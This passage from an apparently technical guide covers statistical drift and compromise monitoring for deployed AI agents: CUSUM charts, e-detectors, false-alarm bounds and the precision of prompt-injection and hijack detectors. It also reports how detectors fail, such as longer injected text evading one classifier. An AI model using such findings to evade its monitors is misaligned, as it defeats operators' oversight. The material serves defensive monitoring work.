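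Separate charts do worse than a chart of the total when a fault affects every group slightly. If all ten groups lose a tenth of their blocks, each group's count falls from 10 to 9, or about a third of a standard deviation. A CUSUM for any one group would take somewhere between 38 and 139 days on average to detect the drop, although the first of the ten to signal would do so sooner. The drop shows more clearly in the total, so the shop should keep that chart and add group charts where faults are likely to concentrate.

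If the total chart and the ten group charts are independent and each gives a false alarm about every 465 days, the shop would get one about every 42 days. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend setting the limits with the overall false alarm rate in mind, which means higher thresholds and longer detection delays on each chart.

They also advise choosing groups so that an unusual cause produces differences between them rather than within them. Grouping sessions by the server, filter version or route that handled them is better for this than grouping by customers' age or location, because software faults tend to affect particular parts of the pipeline. The effects of Anthropic's routing bug, for example, depended on the type of server.

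### Testing the chart before relying on it

The published run lengths apply to ideal data, so the shop should test how its chart performs on its own data. It can start by replaying old counts that were not used to set the baseline. The chart should raise an alarm for known incidents that are large enough, and any alarm it raises should match something in the incident records.

*The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* describes such a replay of a year of hospital maternity records. The baseline rate of babies with low Apgar scores, a measure of health just after birth, was 0.44%. The hospital had 27 cases that year, ten more than expected, and the chart gave alarms during periods when the rate was high. If the hospital had used the chart at the time, it could have investigated while cases were still occurring. The replay does not show whether an investigation would have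 found a preventable cause.

Real incidents are too few to measure the average delay, so the shop also needs to plant changes of known size. It can take a stretch of healthy records, choose a random day and delete each recorded block after that day with a probability of 10%. This simulates a filter that fails for a tenth of traffic. The shop then runs the chart on the altered records, notes when the alarm goes off, and repeats the test perhaps 1,000 times. It should also test changes of 5% and 20%, and changes within a single customer group.

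Planted changes should start on different days because, as Zwetsloot and colleagues point out, some charts are good at detecting changes that begin on the first day of monitoring but poor at detecting later ones. The shop should also run the chart without planted changes to measure the false alarm interval. A hundred healthy days are far too few to check an interval of 465 days directly, so the shop can build longer artificial histories by drawing days at random from the clean period, although this loses any connection between neighbouring days.

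The shop should report the detection delay together with the false alarm interval, because a chart that gives an alarm every day would seem to detect every change within a day. It should also report how many planted changes the chart missed within a fixed time, because the average delay over detected changes leaves out the worst cases.

Deleting log entries tests only the calculation. To test the logging and the alert too, the shop can disable the filter for a tenth of simulated sessions in a copy of the pipeline and check whether the right person receives the alert.

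### Results from medical AI

The most thorough tests of CUSUM on deployed types of AI come from medicine. AI devices that read scans face some of the same problems as agent pipelines. FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* notes that equipment, procedures and patients change over time. The device may also become less accurate without any visible failure.

FDA researchers tested CUSUM on an AI model that looks for breast cancer in mammograms. Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*, simulated 60 days of 100 examinations each with ordinary images, followed by 60 days with images that had passed through a noise-reducing filter. The change raised the model's specificity, the share of cancer-free patients it correctly cleared, from 83.7% to 87.6%, or by about 1.5 standard deviations.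 They repeated this 1,000 times with different examinations:

| Allowance | Threshold | Average delay | Mean interval between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.1 days | 285 days |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.1 days | 990 days |
| 1 | 4 | 7.1 days | 14,979 days |
| 1 | 5 | 8.9 days | No false alarms |

The delays are encouraging, but the longer intervals are uncertain. Each run contained only 60 healthy days, and the figure of 14,979 days is based on about four false alarms across all 1,000 runs. The interval of 990 days is more than twice the theoretical 465 for the same settings. One likely reason is that each sum started at zero and had little time to build up.

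A second experiment shows how much an unsuitable allowance can delay detection. The researchers simulated a fall of 0.6 standard deviations in normally distributed data. With a threshold of 4, the average delay was 26.5 days for an allowance of 0.6 and 184 days for an allowance of 1. When the allowance is larger than the change, the sum shrinks on most days even after the change, so only a run of unusually bad days triggers the alarm. By the δ/2 rule, the best allowance would have been 0.3, which the researchers did not try.

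Assuming normally distributed data also made the false alarm rate look lower than it was for a working classifier. With an allowance of 0.6 and a threshold of 5, the interval between false alarms was 1,251 days for normally distributed data but only 474 days for the measured performance of a small neural network with about the same mean and standard deviation. An operator relying on the theoretical figure would have expected less than half the actual number of false alarms. The average detection delay hardly differed.

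To calculate specificity, a hospital must know which patients have cancer, and it often learns this much later. A follow-up paper, *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis Using CUSUM* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026), instead charted the share of scans that the AI marked as negative. This share can be calculated without knowing the correct answers, and it closely resembles the shop's count of blocks. The chart took an average of five days to detect a change of 1.5 standard deviations, with 293 days between false alarms. For the shop, a change of that size would be about 15 blocks a day.

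The outcome was less favourable when the baseline was short and noisy. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, charted the gap in error rates between two groups of simulated patients, with one value for every 1,200 patients. They planted a change after 20 values, and only about eight of those went into the baseline. They used three random seeds to create different patient populations for each of 16 diseases, or 48 runs in all:

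| Threshold, in standard deviations | Changes detected | Average delay when detected | Mean interval between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 of 48 | 1.5 values | 10 values |
| 6 | 40 of 48 | 2.5 values | 21 values |
| 8 | 38 of 48 | 2.9 values | 52 values |

The errors were concentrated in particular populations. At the middle threshold, one seed accounted for seven of the eight missed changes, and another for all 27 false alarms. The seed with most of the misses had the noisiest baseline. The threshold was a multiple of the baseline's standard deviation, so the noise raised it too high for the planted change to cross. Roy and colleagues conclude that a threshold tuned on one population may not work on another. The shop would face the same problem if it copied a threshold from its English-language service to a new Spanish one.

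All of these planted changes were sudden and lasting, and none came from someone who knew about the chart. The results support using CUSUM to detect a broken filter or a bad update, but provide little evidence of how well it detects an attacker who makes the change gradually.

### Putting the chart into use

Before the chart goes live, the shop should write down who will respond to an alarm and what they will check. The maternity study recommends checking the accuracy of the data first, because a recording error can produce the same signal as a real change. The shop should look for a cause in the pipeline or its traffic only after that check.

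A repair may not have worked, so the shop can restart the CUSUM afterward at half the threshold, or about 25 blocks, instead of at zero. If the fault is still present, this "head start" reduces the average delay in detecting a change of one standard deviation from 10.4 to 6.4 days. The interval between false alarms falls only from 465 to 430 days.

A single odd value may call for a different response than a lasting change. *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* describes how a laboratory separated the two when using AI to look for remaining leukaemia cells in blood and bone marrow. Over six months of live use in 2024, 26 of 874 samples set off individual alerts, so staff had a manageable workload of about one alert a week to investigate. The laboratory's criterion for real drift was at least five samples deviating in the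 same direction on the same day, which never happened. Because the period contained no known fault, the results don't show whether the rule would catch one.

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a wider system on archived chest X-rays at two British hospital trusts. They used CUSUM charts, adjusted for patients' age and sex, to track each finding that two commercial AI products could report. They set each threshold by simulating 5,000 healthy histories and accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm over the study. Four charts gave alarms, although neither supplier had updated its product. The researchers acknowledge that some of these alarms may be due to chance, because they ran many charts without correcting for multiple comparisons.

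The researchers could analyse these charts at only one of the two trusts because the system deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days, and the other trust's data were gone by the time they tried to extract them. A CUSUM with a target delay of ten days can easily take more than a month to detect a small change, so the shop should keep its daily counts indefinitely and the underlying session records for at least several months.

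## Keeping a false-alarm guarantee on text and dependent data

The run lengths in the previous section assume independent, normally distributed counts with a constant mean. Scores computed from text often violate all of these assumptions. Newer methods treat monitoring as a series of bets and can bound the false-alarm rate without assuming a normal distribution. Most of them still require independent sessions, which a real pipeline may not have.

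### Where textbook thresholds go wrong

Single-session scores are often skewed. Most of the shop's sessions might finish in seconds while a few take minutes. If the running times follow an exponential distribution, their standard deviation equals their mean, so the upper Shewhart limit is four times the mean. A healthy session exceeds that limit with probability e⁻⁴, or 1.8%. The chart then gives a false alarm every 55 sessions on average instead of every 370.

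Sessions can also depend on one another. Suppose the shop's 100 daily blocks come from about 20 independent fraudsters who each try five times. The mean is still 100, but the standard deviation is 5 × √20 (about 22) instead of 9.9. The shop's limits of 70.3 and 129.7 would produce a false alarm about every five days.

A good baseline would reveal the larger standard deviation, but dependence between days is a further problem. If neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further day, a sum over many days has about three times the variance it would have if the days were independent. A CUSUM is such a sum, so it crosses its threshold far too often.

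Daily and weekly cycles have a similar effect. Evening customers may write shorter messages, so the distribution of scores shifts every evening and back every morning. The shop can adjust its block counts for such cycles, but they are harder to remove from the text of its replies.

Another common mistake is to repeat an ordinary significance test, which, unlike a control chart, is designed to be used once. If the shop tests each week's replies at the 5% level and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 5% after one week, 40% after ten and 92% after fifty.

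GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for a Python library, simulates the mistake of computing a fresh confidence interval at every check. An AI assistant's true rate of made-up answers stays at 28% for 50 weeks, just below an alarm limit of 30%. Each week a model judges 100 conversations and people review 20 of them. The fresh weekly intervals gave false alarms in weeks 11, 16, 21 and 50. An anytime-valid monitor, whose error limit covers all the weekly checks together, gave none, although its settings allowed a 30% chance of at least one.

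This protection slowed detection. In a second simulation, the rate began to rise after week 15, but the anytime-valid monitor didn't raise an alarm until week 38, when the true rate was already about 55%. The delay was partly because the monitor averaged all the weeks since launch, so the healthy weeks diluted the bad ones. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the paper that describes the library, says that one version's guarantee is only approximate and requires enough human labels in each batch.

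The error can be just as large with real model scores. *Who Drifted* reran a test at the 5% level on a sliding window of a judging model's scores whenever a new score arrived, and the test gave false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. A calibrated Page–Hinkley detector, a relative of CUSUM, kept to its false-alarm limit but detected a real change in the judge only 8% of the time.

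Standard drift-detection software does not necessarily keep a false-alarm guarantee. According to *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026), the popular ADWIN detector limits false alarms within one window of data, but not across all windows, whose number keeps growing.

A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm probability among the looks. For 50 weekly looks, the shop would test at 0.1% instead of 5%. A change would then have to be about 1.6 times as large as without the correction to have an 80% chance of detection in a given week. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) reports the same tradeoff in simulated 30-day periods, where the correction greatly reduced false alarms but often made detectors less sensitive. The shop also has to fix the number of looks in advance, which is awkward for a pipeline that may run for years.

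### How an e-detector works

An e-detector applies the betting idea behind the behavioural-shift test to a live stream of sessions. Before each session, an imaginary gambler chooses a scoring rule that should give higher scores after the suspected change, and a fraction λ that sets the size of the bet. After the session, the return is

r(t) = score of session t − average score of healthy sessions.

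The gambler's wealth is then multiplied by 1 + λr(t). The bet must be small enough that this number stays positive.

As in that test, a gambler who chooses the rule and the bet before seeing the session cannot make money on average if nothing has changed. If the pipeline has changed in a way that raises the scores, the average return is positive, and with a suitable bet the gambler's wealth tends to grow exponentially.

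A single game that starts on the first day is a poor way to find a change that comes much later. Even fair bets tend to shrink a gambler's wealth over a long healthy period, because a 10% loss followed by a 10% gain leaves 99% of the original sum. The gambler would have to win back those losses before any alarm. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new game with 1 unit of money at every observation and adding up the wealth of all the games. The total is

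M(t) = (1 + M(t − 1)) × (1 + λr(t)), with M(0) = 0.

At each step, the gambler adds 1 unit to the running total, M, and bets all of it. The shop raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α, where α is the highest false alarm rate it will accept. For example, an α of 0.001 gives a threshold of 1,000.

In this invented example, healthy sessions have an average score of 0.3 and λ is 0.5:

| Session | Score | Return | Calculation | M |
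|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | (1 + 0) × 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.4 | +0.1 | (1 + 0.95) × 1.05 | 2.05 |
| 3 | 0.9 | +0.6 | (1 + 2.05) × 1.30 | 3.96 |
| 4 | 0.8 | +0.5 | (1 + 3.96) × 1.25 | 6.20 |
| 5 | 1.0 | +0.7 | (1 + 6.20) × 1.35 | 9.72 |

The gambler has paid in 5 units and holds 9.72. If every later session had a return of 0.6, M would pass 1,000 after 17 more sessions. With a return of 0.06, it would take 107 more.

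The threshold bounds the average run length because the games are fair. While nothing has changed, the gambler's expected wealth at the alarm cannot exceed the expected amount paid in. The gambler pays in 1 unit per observation, so this amount equals the average number of observations before the alarm, which is the average run length. The wealth at the alarm is at least 1/α, so the average run length must be too. Shin and colleagues use this property to define an e-detector as any non-negative running total whose expected value when stopped, under any stopping rule that uses only past data, is at most the expected number of observations.

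A threshold of 1,000 would be far too low for a shop that scores all 5,000 of its daily sessions, since it would allow five false alarms a day. Limiting false alarms to one a year requires a threshold of 5,000 × 365, or about 1.8 million. Wealth grows exponentially after a change, so the higher threshold adds relatively little delay. In the example with a return of 0.6, the alarm would come after another 45 sessions instead of 17.

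A procedure can have a long average run length and still often give false alarms early, if its other runs are very long. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) points out this problem. For example, a chart that gives a false alarm immediately half the time, and after 2,000 observations otherwise, has an average run length of about 1,000. E-detectors prevent this because the chance of a false alarm within the first *m* observations is at most *m* divided by the threshold, as *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) explains. With a threshold of 1,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first 100 sessions is at most 10%.

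The proof requires only that the average return, given everything seen so far, is at most zero while the pipeline is healthy, so the observations need not be normally distributed or independent. Shin and colleagues demonstrate this with the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose results varied a lot from season to season. They define the team's normal state as an average points difference of −1 or worse and look for an improvement to above +1. With a threshold of 1,000 games, the e-detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

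They could state a limit for the points difference in advance. This is harder for text, because the operator may not know which property will change or what its healthy average is.

### Learning the direction of change

An operator who chooses a score in advance to detect one expected change can detect that change quickly but may miss all others. A very general score covers more kinds of change but detects each more slowly. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns the scoring rule during monitoring, so the operator does not have to choose one in advance.

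After each observation, the software estimates when a change might have begun. It trains a simple classifier to distinguish observations before and after that point, then uses the classifier's output as the scoring rule for the next bet. If nothing has changed, the classifier learns only chance differences, which give the bets no advantage on new data. If there is a real change, the classifier improves as more changed data arrive.

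The healthy average is unknown, so Zhou and colleagues estimate it by applying the current classifier to a separate calibration set of healthy observations. The classifier must never train on this set. Their guarantee holds only as the set becomes very large, but in simulations without a change, the average run length exceeded its target in every setting except a calibration set of 10 with a target of 10,000. They used 30 calibration observations in their main experiments.

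Thirty calibration scores would be too few for the shop's target of 1.8 million sessions. In one simulation, the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.22, so the average of 30 scores is typically off by about 0.04. If that average is 0.04 too low, healthy sessions give an average return of 0.04. With a fixed scoring rule and a λ of 0.5, each game's wealth typically grows by about 1.4% per session, and M passes 1.8 million after roughly 700 healthy sessions. The shop needs a much larger calibration set, or a signal with fewer observations and therefore a lower threshold.

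Zhou and colleagues compared two main ways of representing the data. One uses embeddings. In the other, a language model proposes yes/no questions about what may have changed, and the software bets on the answers. They also averaged the two detectors, which is allowed because an average of e-detectors is itself an e-detector. They tested these on three collections of data:

| Data | Change | Fastest of the learned detectors |
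|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Share mentioning ambiance rises from 52% to 88% | Yes/no questions, then the average |
| Bird photographs | Yellow bills rise from 17% to 64%, or white crowns from 30% to 95% | The average, then yes/no questions |
| Clinical notes | A supplier updates the AI that drafts the notes | The average and embeddings |

Yes/no questions worked well for the first two collections because a single describable property had changed. For the reviews, the language model soon proposed asking whether a review mentioned the restaurant's atmosphere. The detector using this question was only slightly slower to detect the change than one that used the true difference between the old and new reviews. A fixed detector based on a written description of the right change was surprisingly slow, which suggests that a short description can be a poor guide to where texts lie in an embedding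 space.

The clinical notes came from the rheumatology department of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Each observation recorded how a clinician had edited a draft written by an AI system. The supplier updated the system on 25 February 2026 and disclosed little beyond the date. The update restructured and shortened the drafts. Embeddings capture many small differences at once, which is probably why they detected this broad change sooner than a handful of questions did.

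The questions were still useful for diagnosis. In one run, the share of drafts that seemed to contain unnecessary non-clinical material fell from 93% to 60%. Rheumatologists also reported less unnecessary information in the new drafts. For the shop, an alarm with a statement such as "replies now mention lawyers more often" would be much easier to investigate than a shift in an embedding.

On all three collections, the learned detectors as a group beat the fixed ones chosen without knowledge of the true change, although a well-chosen fixed direction was competitive for yellow bills. The question-based method is expensive, with a typical run of about 250 observations on the clinical notes costing $13.59. At that rate, monitoring every session would cost the shop about $270 a day, so it would probably monitor a sample.

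The theory assumes that observations are independent and have the same distribution until the change. Zhou and colleagues built each stream by drawing notes at random from the 60 days before and after the update, which removes any daily cycle and most of the dependence between neighbouring notes. Their experiments therefore could not test what happens when the assumption fails. The language model that answers the questions must also stay the same, as a judging model must.

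### Alternatives and their assumptions

Conformal martingales don't require an estimate of a healthy average. The operator scores each new observation and ranks it among all observations so far. An observation with the third most unusual score out of 100 has a conformal p-value of about 0.03. When the data are exchangeable, meaning every order of the observations is equally likely, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The operator can therefore bet that small values will become more common.

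One possible bet multiplies the wealth by 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and 1 halves it. The average multiplier is 1 if nothing has changed. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) uses such bets in CUSUM-style procedures. Zhou and colleagues used procedures of this kind as their fixed detectors.

The guarantee is exact even for short streams, but detection can be slow. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the delay of the standard procedures can grow with the square root of the target run length. The delay of their own version grows only with its logarithm. Raising the target from 10,000 to 1 million multiplies the square root by 10 but the logarithm by only 1.5. In a simulation of a related procedure, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, restarting the bets detected the changes that occurred latest about 350 times as fast. These results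 also assume independent observations.

*DeepLLR-CUSUM* instead learns the terms of the CUSUM from data. It trains a neural network to estimate how much more likely each observation is after a change than before it, then adds up the logarithms of these ratios. It sets the threshold by block bootstrap, which builds artificial histories from runs of consecutive observations and so preserves short-range dependence. On hourly network data and simulated changes, the average detection delay was 1.2 to 1.3 observations, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 for an ordinary CUSUM. The changes were evidently large, since the ordinary CUSUM also detected them almost at once. The network needs examples of changed data, and the threshold is reliable only if future healthy traffic resembles the past traffic used in the bootstrap.

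*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies sequential testing within a session instead of across sessions. A verifier model scores the agent's progress after every step. E-valuator then computes the ratio of how likely the scores so far would be in a failing run to how likely they would be in a successful one. To set the alarm threshold, it takes the ratio's highest value in each successful calibration run and chooses a level that few of these values exceed. Using the highest value from the whole run accounts for checking the ratio after every step and allows the steps to depend on each other in any way.

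The runs must be independent and come from the same distribution as the calibration runs, which people must label as successful or failed. With the paper's settings, a 5% limit on false alarms requires at least 116 successful runs. The method stayed within its false-alarm limits on six datasets. On one set of questions, with a very loose limit of 40%, it flagged 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones. Using the verifier's raw scores instead caught 84% of the failing runs but flagged 60% of the successful ones. Sadhuka and colleagues tested for wrong answers, so a hijacked session that still produces the right answer could go unnoticed.

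| Method | Needed in advance | Assumption while healthy | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-detector with a stated limit | The limit | The expected score, given the past, stays within the limit | Average run length |
| Learned bets of Zhou and colleagues | Healthy calibration data | Independent observations with one distribution | Average run length, approximately |
| Conformal martingale | No calibration data | Exchangeable observations | Average run length or the chance of any false alarm |
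| DeepLLR-CUSUM | Healthy and changed data | Future traffic resembles the baseline | Average run length, approximately |
| E-valuator | Labelled runs | Independent runs; steps may depend on each other | Share of successful runs flagged |

### When a single conversation is too short

A false-alarm guarantee is of little use if the detector misses the change. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, found this problem with standard detectors such as CUSUM and EWMA.

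In the first of two experiments, models solved short maths problems that a user revealed piece by piece. Keeping the model's earlier replies in the conversation lowered the success rate by 21 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 29 for Mistral-7B. Şenol then replayed the sessions as a stream that switched partway from those without the earlier replies to those with them. With thresholds set for a 5% false alarm rate, the best detector found 6.7% of the switches, which is hardly better than chance.

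The second experiment used 100-turn conversations in which the model had to track a budget, an inventory or a similar record. Accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns, while the measured similarity between GPT-4o-mini's repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Şenol suggests that a model that has adopted a wrong figure can reason from it coherently and repeatedly, so measures of consistency and coherence do not fall with accuracy.

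The decline also began at the first turn, before any detector could collect a baseline. To separate this problem from others, Şenol prevented the decline by giving the models a correct summary of the record at each turn, and made the questions harder or easier on a schedule. A CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o-mini detected these changes in 6 of 18 conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B.

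This failure is partly due to the rule's design, which did not allow an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. A later version without that restriction detected 14 of 18 changes on Llama but gave false alarms in 3 of 12 conversations that had no change. Both versions tracked accuracy, which operators can rarely measure in live traffic.

The remaining difficulty is the amount of data. If a detector averages the last *W* answers from each of *m* conversations, and the answers are independent, the smallest drop it can find 80% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate is

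(1.645σ₀ + 0.84σ₁)/√(mW),

where σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong answer before and after the change. For an initial accuracy of 80% and a window of 20 answers, that is 24 percentage points for one conversation, 10 for six and 5 for eighteen. Dividing the 5% among 67 looks raises these figures to 38, 15 and 9 points. The changes in the experiment were only 10 to 30 points.

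An e-detector would not remove this limit, because a guarantee against false alarms adds no information to twenty answers. Pooling conversations does add information. When Şenol combined six conversations at a time, a CUSUM detected all three kinds of scheduled change in both models. Only four combined streams, two per model, had no change, and one of them gave a false alarm, so the true false alarm rate is very uncertain. The shop has thousands of sessions a day to pool, and it could chart them by turn number to find declines that always begin early in a conversation.

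### Handling dependence between sessions

Pooling brings back dependence, since sessions on the same day share customers, tools and events. Xie proposes treating all interactions as one process in which each prompt, response and piece of feedback can influence the next. The operator would then look for a change in the distribution of a score given its past, instead of in its overall distribution.

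The shop could do this by adding the previous few hours' blocks to the model that predicts its counts. Four blocks would be normal in an ordinary hour but suspiciously few just after a burst of fraud. Xie also recommends suspending old calibration guarantees after an alarm until the operator has rebuilt them for the new conditions. The paper is a discussion article without experiments, so it does not show how well such predictions would work on agent traffic.

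A stated limit is the simplest way to keep an exact guarantee. Suppose the shop is confident that the chance of a refund in a healthy pipeline never exceeds 4%, whatever has happened so far. It can set the return to 0.96 for a session with a refund and −0.04 for any other. These bets cannot make money on average while the limit holds, even if sessions influence each other. But if the daytime rate is normally 2% and a fault raises it to 3.5%, the bets still lose money on average. The shop can reduce this blind spot by setting a separate limit for each hour, as long as it does so beforehand.

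Saha and Ramdas's detectors don't require the user to say in advance whether a rate will rise or fall. One of them covers data in which the chance of an event depends only on whether the previous observation was an event. Dependence on observations before that one would need a different model. The simpler model could describe a filter that is more likely to block a session just after blocking another.

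No general method gives an exact guarantee for every kind of dependence. The method in *Conformal changepoint localization* (2026), which estimates when a change happened after the fact, keeps its guarantee if observations more than a fixed number of steps apart are independent. According to the paper, guarantees beyond that case are usually only approximate, and observations far enough apart often behave almost as if they were independent.

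The shop can use this by monitoring a sample. Each week, it draws 500 sessions at random, with at most one per customer, and shuffles them before computing the scores. This removes daily and weekly cycles from the order and keeps repeated attempts by the same fraudster from counting several times. However, an alarm can then come only at the end of a week, and a fraud wave that lasts a month will still affect four samples in a row.

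## What an alarm is worth when compromise is rare

The methods described so far limit how often false alarms occur. But someone who has just received an alarm needs to know the precision, which is the chance that the alarm is true.

### Calculating precision

Suppose attackers hijack five of the shop's 5,000 daily sessions, and a detector catches 80% of hijacked sessions and wrongly flags 1% of healthy ones. It flags four of the five hijacked sessions and about 50 of the 4,995 healthy ones. Staff get about 54 alerts a day, of which four are correct, so the precision is 4/54, or 7.4%.

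In general, if π is the prevalence, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate (the share of healthy sessions that the detector flags), then

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

The term πd is the share of all sessions that are hijacked and flagged, and (1 − π)f is the share that are healthy and flagged. When π is small, the false-positive rate affects precision far more than the detection rate does. A detector that caught all five hijacked sessions but wrongly flagged 1% of healthy ones would have a precision of only 9%. One that caught four and wrongly flagged 0.1% would reach 44%.

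The formula is a case of Bayes' theorem, which Axelsson (1999) applied to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. In Axelsson's example, a small network produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave ten records each, so one record in 50,000 comes from an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be true. Axelsson assumed these figures, but the conclusion holds for any rare attack.

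The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that a session is healthy. When the shop's detector doesn't flag a session, the probability that it is healthy rises only from 99.9%, the rate across all sessions, to 99.98%.

The same calculation is often easier with odds. Before an alert, the odds that a session is hijacked are 1 to 999. An alert multiplies them by *d*/*f*, which is 80, so they become 80 to 999, which is again a probability of 7.4%. Further evidence multiplies the odds in the same way if it is independent of the first alert.

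### Alarms from charts

Suppose the shop runs 50 charts for its tools, servers and customer groups. If each gives a false alarm every 465 days on average, the shop gets 50 × 365/465, or about 39 false alarms a year. If one real compromise occurs each year and sets off one alarm, about one alarm in 40 is true.

That precision of 2.5% is worse than the session detector's, but the shop investigates only 39 false alarms a year instead of about 18,000. If an investigation takes two hours, the shop spends about 80 hours a year to find one compromise. This could easily be worthwhile if the compromise would otherwise let through ten fraudulent refunds a day for months. To decide whether an alarm deserves a response, the shop therefore has to compare the cost of investigating with the harm that early discovery would prevent, as well as consider precision.

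### What tests with many attacks conceal

Published tests usually contain a much higher share of attacks than an operator would encounter. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of detectors that read agent session records. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share.

They then tested their own detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent sessions. The detector with an AUROC of 0.879 was a logistic regression on which tools the agent called and simple features such as session length. It caught 77% of the attacks and flagged 19% of the harmless sessions. About half of the test sessions were attacks, so about 80% of its alerts in the test were true. At a prevalence of 2%, the same rates give the precision of 0.076 mentioned earlier. At 0.1%, the precision is 0.004, and the shop would have to read about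 960 false alerts a day to find four hijacked sessions.

Precision also depends on what the harmless sessions are like. AgentDrift includes "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are easy to mistake for attacks. The detector flagged 39% of these but only 12% of ordinary harmless sessions. At a prevalence of 2%, its precision would be 0.117 if every harmless session were ordinary and 0.039 if every one were a hard negative. At the shop, a product recall that brings in many unusual but honest refund requests could lower precision in a similar way, even if the detector and the number of attacks stayed the same.

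New tools also caused false alarms. Abbasi and colleagues simulated tools added after training by hiding some tool names during testing. With every name hidden, the logistic regression flagged 66% of harmless sessions. A neural network that reads the sequence of tool calls had been the better detector, with an AUROC of 0.936, but its AUROC fell to 0.674 and its false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. The network had never seen an unknown tool in training, so its response to one was essentially arbitrary. Randomly hiding a fifth of the tool names during training kept the false-positive rate between 5% and 7%.

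None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift worked on AgentDojo, a second benchmark with recorded runs of real models. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.52, no better than guessing. One detector that reads the full text had scored 0.999 on AgentDrift, probably because it had learned patterns left by the way the data were made. For example, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of the harmless training sessions but in fewer than 5% of the attacked ones. AgentDojo has a similar weakness, since five fixed attack phrases appear in almost every hijacked session and in no harmless one.

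AlignmentCheck did transfer. It is a published prompt for having a language model judge whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request, and it needs no training. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.93 with either Llama 3.3 70B or Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge. Even so, at a prevalence of 2%, its precision would be 0.096 on AgentDojo and 0.073 on AgentDrift with Llama, and 0.320 and 0.054 with Claude.

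All these figures are for attackers who do not try to avoid the detector. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the attacker's injected text, the logistic regression's detection rate fell from 77% to 3%, because the model had learned to associate short tool outputs with attacks. They did not check whether the longer injections would still hijack an agent.

In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) made a similar calculation for agents that fail silently, for example by giving up on a task while replying politely. Their monitor uses the model's internal activations, the text and any tool errors to measure how far a session is from a set of trusted successful ones. In their test, 87% of sessions were failures, so nearly 98% of alerts were correct. With a false-positive rate of 10% and a detection rate of 63%, 25%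 of alerts would be correct if 5% of sessions failed, and 6% if 1% did. A stricter threshold with a 5% false-positive rate would raise these shares to 38% and 10%, while lowering the detection rate only to 58%.

Detectors of planted instructions also raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. For the best detector in a table from *PIDS-Bench* (2026), precision, the share of alerts that are true, falls from 0.893 when 10% of inputs contain an attack to 0.431 at 1% and 0.070 at 0.1%. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector that catches 98% of attacks made through an agent's memory but also flags between 25% and 58% of harmless sessions, because healthy agents base their actions on memory too. Even if 10% of sessions were attacks, fewer than a third of its alerts would be true.

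Some detectors do better. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), four detectors had almost no false positives on two agent benchmarks and caught more than half of the planted instructions on each. Two of them, built for text that reaches agents from untrusted sources, caught more than 70%. But at a prevalence of 0.1% and a detection rate of 70%, the false-positive rate must be 0.07% or lower for at least half of the alerts to be true. To be reasonably sure of a rate that low, an operator would need to test more than 4,000 harmless inputs without a false positive.

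The shop has enough traffic for such a test, and it doesn't need to label every session. Almost all of its sessions are healthy, so the share a detector flags is close to the detector's false-positive rate. The detection rate is much harder to measure because that requires real or planted attacks.

### Longer intervals between false alarms

A higher threshold makes each chart's false alarms rarer but delays true ones. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give a formula for the shortest average delay that any method can achieve when false alarms are rare:

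delay ≈ ln(γ) / I,

where γ is the average run length and I measures how much one observation reveals about the change. For a normally distributed signal whose mean shifts by δ standard deviations, I is δ²/2.

Because the delay depends on the logarithm of γ, long intervals are fairly cheap. For a shift of one standard deviation, I is 0.5, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds ln(10)/0.5, or 4.6 days. Starting from the CUSUM's delay of 10.4 days, the shop's 50 charts would perform roughly as follows:

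| Interval between false alarms, per chart | False alarms a year, all 50 charts | True alarms, with one compromise a year | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 465 days | 39 | 1 in 40 | 10 days |
| 1,500 days | 12 | 1 in 13 | 13 days |
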